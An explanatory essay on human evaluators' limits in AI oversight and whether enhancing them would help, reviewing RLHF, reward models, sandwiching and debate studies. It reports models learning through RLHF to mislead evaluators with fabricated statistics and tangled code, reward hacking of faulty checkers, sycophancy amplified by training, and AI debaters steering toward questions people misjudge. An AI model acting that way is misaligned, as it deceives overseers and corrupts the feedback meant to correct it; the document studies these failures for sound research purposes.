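# Which Human Limits Cause Errors in Overseeing AI, and Whether Enhancing Human Minds Would Fix Them

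## What human evaluators do and where they can fail

Human evaluators judge whether an AI system's output is correct or good. AI companies use these judgments, known as feedback, to train their systems or to choose between versions of a system. When a mistaken judgment enters the training data, the system learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator wrongly liked. One proposed response is to make evaluators more capable, with drugs, implants, genetics or some other means. Whether that would work depends on why they make mistakes. Someone who misses a bug because they have never seen that kind before needs different help from someone who misses it because they are tired at the end of the week.

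### From one rating to a trained model

The main method for turning feedback into AI behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. A parent might ask a chatbot whether a child with a fever needs to see a doctor. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes a physician, Alice Chiao, who puts questions like this to AI models and looks for replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Chiao works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor's experts grade each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria they write after consulting others in their field, and training then pushes the model toward replies that earn good grades.

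Many evaluators see two answers to the same question and mark which is better, often on a scale of five or eight points running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily do more. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, they read part of a real, anonymized conversation, write a summary of what the user was trying to do, and then critique several possible replies and rate them from one to seven.

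These ratings usually reach the chatbot by way of a second model. Training involves scoring far more outputs than people could read, and people are expensive: Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. So developers train a reward model, which takes in a piece of text and returns a single number predicting how well people would rate it. In a common version, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

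1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability near one or zero. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices evaluators made. The chatbot then generates new answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies repeat this cycle with fresh data.

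No step in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what a person with limited time rates as correct; and what the reward model predicts that person would say. The reward model inherits the weaknesses of the ratings. If evaluators tend to approve confident answers, the chatbot is rewarded for confidence and becomes more confident, whether or not it is right more often.

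Some ratings never enter training. When the Guardian reported on people who rate Google's AI products, Google replied that the ratings help measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*). Much training also now uses no human ratings. Where a computer can check the result, as with a math problem that has a known answer or a program that has to pass tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. AI models also rate other models' answers, for less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate. Lambert cites research in which the best mix of human and AI ratings sent most items to an AI rater and a set of difficult ones to people. Human judgment is therefore increasingly concentrated on cases that are hard to settle any other way.

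### What evaluators judge in 2026

The workforce is large and varies in expertise. Cox (2026) obtained an internal document showing that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes job listings that range from generalist work, finding errors in AI search output for $50 an hour, to specialist work in psychiatry, which pays up to $350 an hour for tasks that include checking a model's output against clinical standards. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that experts make up 30% of participants on the data-work platform Prolific.

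Part of the experts' job is to find questions that the model still gets wrong. They write clinical cases, legal questions and math problems, then mark the answers. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. When he enters one into the latest ChatGPT, he gets an answer within half an hour, and somebody then has to decide whether it is right.

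Evaluators also judge agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own. To do this, they review a record of everything the agent did. In *OSReward* (2026), a set of test cases built from agents operating computers, each record contains an instruction and a series of steps, and each step includes a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. People spent roughly 800 hours labeling and rechecking these records. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) checked the records of industrial agents for fabricated information and spent 8 to 12 minutes on each. The three experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) spent an average of 68 minutes per case comparing two rival plans for testing an agent, along with the code for each plan and the agent's own source code and logs.

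In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who worked on these problems at OpenAI, reduced all evaluators' work to answering yes-or-no questions whose true answers exist but are usually unavailable. Examples include whether an agent harmed anyone during a long run and whether a piece of AI safety research is any good. Leike thought that developers could still pay people to answer most such questions at the time, but expected that to change.

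### Where each limit strikes

In the example of the feverish child, the chatbot's reply might be clear and mostly sound but recommend aspirin in its fourth paragraph. Aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children with viral infections. If the evaluator approves the reply, they have accepted a wrong output as right, which is called a false approval. This error could happen in several ways.

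Evaluators may first go wrong while reading. A lapse of *attention* is a failure to notice an error in plain view that the evaluator would otherwise have recognized. For example, a pediatrician who would never give a child aspirin might skim past the word at the end of a long shift.

*Time* is the limit when the evaluator knows what to check and how to check it, but has to give a verdict before finishing. For example, a reviewer may intend to look up every drug in a reply but run out of time while checking the second. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated Google's Gemini models and whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

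Other failures occur during checking. An evaluator lacks *knowledge* when a fact needed for the judgment is neither in their memory nor in the material before them. For example, someone who has never heard of Reye's syndrome may see nothing wrong with a recommendation to give a feverish child aspirin. Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, used to tell people who rated Gemini to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. Skipping works only if evaluators can tell what they don't know, and sometimes the material they are shown omits the fact they need. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of the hand. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, which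 looked the same as reaching for it.

*Reasoning ability* is the limit when an evaluator has the relevant facts and enough time but still cannot work out what follows from them. For example, a programmer reviewing code in which two processes write to the same file may understand every line and still spend a whole afternoon without seeing the one order of events that corrupts the data. Casper and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF can reduce them, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental. They admit that the line between the two categories is not sharp, and the study does not show that the evaluators took long enough or knew everything they needed to know.

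The evaluator then reaches a verdict. *Prior belief* distorts it when an opinion the evaluator already held determines how they weigh what they read. For example, an evaluator whose parents treated every fever with aspirin reads the paragraph as common sense and doesn't check it further.

*Deference* is accepting an answer because the model gave it, without checking it independently. For example, a reviewer who has seen forty good medical answers in a row might approve the forty-first without checking it. *Beyond Final Answers* guarded against a version of this by telling human reviewers to ignore an AI judge's assessment of each record until they had reached their own verdict.

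*Persuasion* occurs when the way an answer is presented influences the evaluator's verdict more than its content warrants. The reply about the fever is warm, assured and neatly organized, and the evaluator mistakes these qualities for medical competence. *Deception* goes further by giving the evaluator a false belief about the facts, for instance by citing a pediatric guideline that does not exist. Neither term, as used here, requires intent on the model's part, since training that rewards approval can produce misleading answers without anybody planning them.

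Some bad ratings have nothing to do with these limits. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators per item, which gives them a reason to work less carefully. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their ratings, and Cox found that several had lost their jobs for doing so. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, which greater intelligence would not fix.

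### Why a rating does not reveal its cause

A rating doesn't show how the evaluator reached it. The tired pediatrician, the reviewer who ran out of time and the one who trusted an invented guideline all give the aspirin reply the same rating, so the reward model learns the same thing from each.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers from small language models before and after RLHF. The models barely improved at the tasks, but people accepted a larger share of their wrong answers after training. That share rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 on programming problems.

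One question concerned open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that redirecting funds toward these journals would bring publishers more money, and it supported this answer with fabricated statistics about how much open access adds to national economies. The evaluator agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

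Several limits could explain the evaluator's mistake. The evaluator had three minutes, and the source texts in this test run to about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which most people need far longer to read. With another half hour, they might have compared the quotations with the text. But a sharper reader could have rejected the statistics without opening the source, because even if genuine, they were about gains to whole economies and supported no conclusion about publishers' income. Someone who knew the publishing business might have doubted the answer from the start. Or perhaps the evaluator stopped checking because the figures looked authoritative.

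The same question arises with the programs. After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the small, separately named parts that make code easy to follow. Evaluators resorted to writing a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only about a quarter of the much larger set that came with the problem. The evaluator may have needed more than ten minutes to check such code, or may have been unable to judge it however long they had. Wen and colleagues kept the time limit for each task fixed and did not compare evaluators of different ability, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Finding out would take an experiment that changes one condition and holds the others fixed. Researchers already have part of the method in sandwiching, where non-experts oversee a model that outperforms them and the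 result is scored by experts or against known answers.

### What enhancement means

Cognitive enhancement, broadly defined, is any intervention that raises a mind's abilities above their present level. It includes drugs such as stimulants (already in use), electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain, and genetic selection, in which prospective parents choose among embryos partly by genes linked to intelligence. It also includes brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a machine, and emulation, which would run a copy of a particular brain on a computer but has not yet been done with a human brain.

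Speed enhancement lets a mind do the same thinking in less time, while quality enhancement lets it do thinking that it could not do before, even with ample time.

The aspirin reply suggests that whether greater intelligence would prevent an evaluator's error depends on the error's cause. A reviewer who thought twice as fast might get through the whole list of drugs before the timer ran out, but so might an ordinary reviewer with twice the time. A brilliant reviewer who had never heard of Reye's syndrome could still approve the reply unless something prompted them to look up aspirin, which an ordinary reviewer could do just as well.

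## Deciding which errors damage the feedback

Some mistakes by evaluators barely affect the model trained on their feedback, while others can ruin it. Two groups of evaluators can have the same accuracy, meaning the same share of correct verdicts, and still produce feedback of very different quality.

### Same accuracy, different verdicts

Suppose nine people judge whether medical answers are safe. Each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are slips. One misreads a dose, another is tired, and a slip by one makes a slip by the next no more likely. This is *random error*, which differs from evaluator to evaluator and averages out over many judgments. If the nine vote, the verdict is right whenever at least five of them are, which has a probability of

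C(9,5) × 0.75^5 × 0.25^4 + ... + C(9,9) × 0.75^9 ≈ 0.95,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine.

Suppose instead that nine people are each right 95% of the time on most answers but know little about dangerous drug reactions. When an answer has a flaw involving such a reaction, each person misses it 80% of the time. If 4 answers in 15 have such a flaw, each person's accuracy is again 75%. Voting makes the group nearly perfect on the other answers, but the majority approves the flawed ones about 98% of the time, compared with 80% for one person. Over all answers, the group's vote is right about 74% of the time, which is no better than one person alone.

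The second group makes a *systematic error*, which most evaluators make in the same direction, so collecting more judgments does not remove it. One source is a gap in knowledge that evaluators share. Another is the evaluators' own biases, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*. AI judges also share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, describes one study in which nine leading AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

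### What random mistakes cost

Random error also does limited harm when evaluators compare two answers. Suppose a share p of careful evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B, and each recorded choice then flips by accident with probability e. The share of recorded choices that favor A becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If each label flips with probability e, the majority's margin over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the majority still favors the same answer as long as e is below one half. For example, if 80% of careful evaluators prefer A and one label in five flips, 68% of the recorded choices still favor A. A developer can make up for the smaller margin by collecting more labels, and in this example needs nearly four times as many to measure it equally well. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same relation for a method that trains a model directly on people's comparisons,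 but treats the shrinkage as a defect because the model learns preferences that are too weak.

For verdicts of "right" or "wrong", the corresponding quantity is

J = (share of right outputs approved) − (share of wrong outputs approved).

If evaluators make both kinds of mistake at the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that, with random errors, a model improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. While J stays positive, lowering it only slows the improvement. They then trained a small model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of its rewards, and learning reversed at the point the mathematics had predicted.

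Random errors do more harm in real training runs. In the studies Gupta and Joshi collected, one model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions reached 72% on a set of math problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning also produces a worse final model, and one set of experiments found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. More labels and longer training can often offset random errors.

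### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors in feedback follow a pattern that the model can learn, while random errors do not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that when feedback rewards a simple habit such as flattery across many examples, adopting the habit greatly improves the model's training score.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training two small language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker erred at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as with an accurate one. The researchers then made it approve any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly did the sums properly, but improvement stalled because nearly every answer earned full reward.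 When the word was "python", they wrote imitation computer code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true one. Another accepted them on only one side and produced worse models, even though it began with fewer false approvals. Wrong rejections usually did less damage than wrong approvals. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving.

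A false approval can be systematic and still do little harm. Gupta and Joshi call a false approval exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They describe incomplete software tests that consistently passed some faulty programs. Training scores rose by about 8 points, but the model didn't learn to produce more of those faults or get worse on new problems. By contrast, an AI judge tended to approve replies that opened with a stock phrase, and after training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

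RLHF can turn a mild preference shared by human evaluators into a model's usual behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes one such preference, favoring answers that endorse a user's false belief over answers that correct it. In the paper's model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the standard reward model, this gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, then at β = 5 the trained model does so about 65% of the time.

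Shapira and colleagues also looked for this tilt in publicly available reward models. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the top-scoring answer from larger batches, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their mathematics predicts.

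Some of the bias may come from reward models rather than from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and trained models used as judges respond to superficial features such as length, jargon and vagueness. These features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. More capable human evaluators would not remove a bias that arises when a reward model generalizes badly from sound ratings.

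A measured error rate also goes out of date once AI systems learn to exploit human errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Even if people err on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, trained debaters could steer toward mostly those questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do safety research, training removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

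Developers can still learn something from a judge's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than when it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it. But they also report a far more accurate checker that raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### Better evaluators and stricter ones

Counting only false approvals is flawed because an evaluator can avoid them all by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates an evaluator's ability from their willingness to reject.

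The theory treats each output as giving the evaluator some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap: some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The evaluator rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups are in the evaluator's mind, and *strictness* is how low they set the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the usual measure of sensitivity is

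d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected),

pronounced "d-prime". Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is zero. An evaluator who cannot tell right from wrong has a d′ of zero, however much they reject.

Suppose one evaluator catches 70% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of right ones. Their d′ is 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. A second evaluator catches 85% of wrong outputs, which halves the false approvals, but also rejects 37% of right ones. Their d′ is 1.036 − (−0.332), also about 1.37, so they are stricter than the first evaluator but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

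Which of these two evaluators is more accurate depends on how many of the model's outputs are right. If nine in ten are right, the first evaluator is correct 79% of the time and the second 65%. If only one in ten is right, the first is correct 71% of the time and the second 83%. An evaluator's accuracy can therefore rise or fall as a model improves, even if their judgment stays the same.

Greater strictness can still be useful. In the programming experiments of Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, false approvals hurt the trained model more than false rejections did at the same J. But a developer may be able to make evaluators stricter by changing their instructions or pay, without needing more capable minds. Like accuracy, d′ is an average over many outputs. An evaluator can have an excellent overall d′ but a d′ close to zero on invented citations, so d′ has to be measured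 separately for each kind of flaw.

### The experiment of 2024

Wen and colleagues tested whether training exploits human evaluators in practice, and found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF. In one task, a model read a question about a long text, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 people who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could write and run tests. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

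The reading model went through RLHF twice, with different reward models. One was trained on human judgments of arguments in this task, and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward left hard cases untested, as the evaluators had.

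The model was hardly more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators approved more of its answers and made more mistakes in judging them. The table's false-approval figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
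| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater leniency alone probably doesn't explain the errors, because it would have raised approval of both kinds of answer, and total approval rose by only 6 points while false approvals rose by 24.

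The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people.

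In another run, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with true ones, rewarding the model only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the model learned to mislead because the flawed rewards didn't match the truth. It is still unclear whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead. The researchers had already screened out careless and inaccurate evaluators, keeping 35 of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task and 10 of the 20 for the programming task, and everyone who remained had experience with the task.

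### What later work changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that during training on the reading task, the software cut each text off after fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that this left the model without the information it needed to answer more than 85% of the questions. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward answers only for sounding convincing, not for being correct.

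Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full text and used a newer language model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the text but kept their other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward increased. The full text therefore explains much of the improvement, but not the whole difference from the original result.

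In a reply that Chandna and colleagues printed with their critique, Wen and colleagues wrote that cutting off long inputs is common practice, and that withholding the text from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source. Some evaluators do work that way. But this means the reading experiment shows what happens when the source of the reward can't check the facts, which is a narrower finding than showing that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

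The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the part of the study with human evaluators, so the finding that people approved these wrong answers at these rates stands. They also do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the work on flattery and on broken checkers supports this. The size of the effect in a well-built system remains uncertain.

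Giving the reward model the text fixed the reading experiment. The model was still one trained on general chatbot ratings, so the fix did not depend on a more capable judge.

Any proposed remedy, such as a longer time limit, access to the source or a more intelligent evaluator, has to reduce the systematic false approvals that training can exploit. To test whether it does, a developer can collect outputs that share a flaw and measure how many of them evaluators approve with and without the remedy, while checking that they don't simply reject more of everything. The developer then has to train the model on the improved feedback and measure again, because evaluators who learn to spot invented statistics, for example, may still leave the model with an incentive to cite genuine ones that don't support its answer.

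## Designing a test that separates the causes

To separate the causes of evaluators' mistakes, researchers start with a task that has ground truth, an answer they treat as correct when scoring judgments. They then choose evaluators who fall short of that answer for a known reason, such as a tight deadline or a subject they never studied. The researchers change one limit, keep the others fixed and see whether the evaluators make fewer mistakes. Finally, they compare the evaluators' score with the score they could have got by following a simple rule, such as always agreeing with the model.

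Much of this method comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.

### Cotra's proposal

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2021, had learned from a vast amount of medical writing, but it tended to answer questions about illness like a random internet user. People who knew less medicine than the model had no obvious way to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had got it. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practicing on problems like this by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group looks for a way to reproduce the more capable group's judgments without its help.

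In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to train it equally well. In another, the overseers know very little economics or physics. In a third, people who speak only one of the two languages oversee translations between them, perhaps with a dictionary.

These examples mix several limits together. People who can't code lack facts about the programming language, have no practice in reasoning about programs, and need longer to read one. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler approach, in which experimenters take people who can do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. The experimenters then know what is missing and can give it back.

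Sandwiching requires someone who does better than the model, or at least a known answer. Cotra guessed that methods that had worked for overseers of varying ability in several subjects would probably keep working once a model surpassed everyone. No sandwiching experiment can test this guess directly, because nobody would be left to score the result. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

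### The first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of Cotra's idea. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could chat with an AI assistant before choosing. The study used known answers in place of experts. Participants could not retrain the assistant, so they only had to reach the right answer with its help.

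The researchers used two sets of questions that put people at a disadvantage in different ways. MMLU draws on practice exams from high school to professional level. Few people have studied more than a handful of its subjects, so they mainly lack knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words that any educated reader can follow. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they lacked time.

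| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the assistant's help, people did far better than alone, and about 10 points better than the model at its best. But the figures come from only four people per task. Five people started each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the person in each group who did much better unaided than the rest and also beat the model, since such a person doesn't need the model's help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody overseeing a real system would. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by less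 than one point from the first half of the work to the second.

On MMLU, pooling four people's answers removed about a fifth of their errors when they had worked alone, but only about a tenth when they had used the assistant. The assistant may therefore have replaced some of their individual mistakes with shared ones. The participants also became overconfident. Pooled MMLU answers with the highest confidence the scale allowed were still wrong 19% of the time.

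### Knowing or deferring

Participants said they cross-examined the assistant by asking it for individual facts before asking the whole question, or by restarting the chat to see whether it would contradict itself. Bowman and colleagues thought these tactics helped. Recchia and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts, along with those from a replication that used a stronger model, and found that answers on MMLU tended to be worse after longer conversations. Participants in the original experiment sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, compared with 3.6 and 5.8 in the replication. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when participants sent no messages.

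Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score k + (1 − k)/4, which matches the observed 57.2% if k is about 0.43. If they stop guessing and defer to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they score

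0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

which is almost exactly what the assisted participants achieved. The calculation is generous to this strategy, because it assumes that people always recognize what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can.

The strategy stops working as models improve. If the model's accuracy is a, the strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − a). This is 18 points in the example above, but only 2 points when the model is right 95% of the time. If people are right on only 90% of the questions they think they know, overruling such a model makes the result worse. The strategy also never catches a mistake on a subject the evaluator doesn't know.

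The transcripts don't prove that people behaved this way, because hard questions produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. Asking for an answer and copying it also requires fewer than five messages.

On QuALITY, the length of the conversation didn't affect accuracy. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, so knowing the answers or deferring to the assistant can't explain the gain. Participants asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for it in the text. The assistant saved them time by finding the right passage, which they could check themselves. On MMLU, they had nothing to check the assistant against because they weren't allowed to look anything up.

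### Why deference has to be a baseline

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions on which people's own knowledge would rarely help. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, but could not search online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

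Participants were right 55% of the time before they used the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answer every time, so the 16-point gain doesn't show successful oversight.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before they started asking questions. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate. They also trusted the model less: using it multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the other group. The arguments may have just made people warier of everything the model told them, because their trust did not fall measurably more on the questions where it was wrong. But if they had only become warier,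 they would have lost accuracy where the model was right, and they did not measurably do so. The experiment was too small to settle whether general wariness explains the result.

Deferring to the model every time gives more right answers here than the participants gave, but it is useless as feedback. It approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so J, the gap between the two rates, is zero. The participants' J was about 0.2. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong, which means they accepted roughly 62% of its wrong answers, and their overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of its right ones. An oversight method can give fewer right answers than deference and still provide better feedback, so a test should report how it compares with deference on both accuracy and J.

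People often do worse than the model that advises them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants scored 76% at detecting deception with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This typically happened when the AI was better than the people.

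*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes one exception. An AI assistant was better than unaided reviewers of court filings on every requirement they had to check, but reviewers working with the assistant generally did better than either the assistant or the reviewers alone. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

Another useful baseline has the person and the AI judge each case independently, then combines their answers, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). This keeps the AI from influencing the person's initial judgment. If people who talk to an AI do no better than the combined answers, the conversation hasn't improved performance over this baseline.

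### When the AI is a poor liar

Evaluators can seem resistant to deception because nobody has seriously tried to deceive them. Researchers at New York University ran into this problem when they asked five people who had never programmed to judge claims about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output the program produced. In some rounds, two AIs debated the answer. In others, called consultancy, one AI (the consultant) argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decided whether to believe it. The researchers picked the consultant's side at random, so a judge who always believed it would be right about half the time.

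In the first trial, GPT-4 Turbo argued, and the judges chose correctly in all ten consultancies and eight of the ten debates. In the second, which used harder programs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, they chose correctly in nine of the ten consultancies and eight of the ten debates. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people who know nothing about programming are very hard to fool about it. The judges did slightly worse when they heard both sides, but with so few cases that gap could easily be chance.

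A simpler explanation for the high consultancy scores is that the AIs argued badly for wrong answers. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world". The consultant assigned the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the input met the condition through an "abstract logic", and the judge rejected this argument. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions contained any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. The average confidence in the second trial also implies that only two of its ten consultants argued for the wrong answer.

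The researchers concluded that their setting was invalid and dropped the project in that form. A test can show whether a protection works only if a dishonest consultant can fool a judge who lacks it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later used much stronger models and found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy once the judge is capable enough. Their judges were AI models, so the NYU question about human judges is still open.

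Recchia's experiment has a similar weakness. Many participants who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself, which wouldn't work on a model that gave consistent answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the ground truth can also be mistaken for errors by evaluators. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, in which a solution counts as right if it passes a set of tests. OpenAI had three experts review every problem before it released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second check of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function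 name that the instructions never mentioned, so working solutions could fail.

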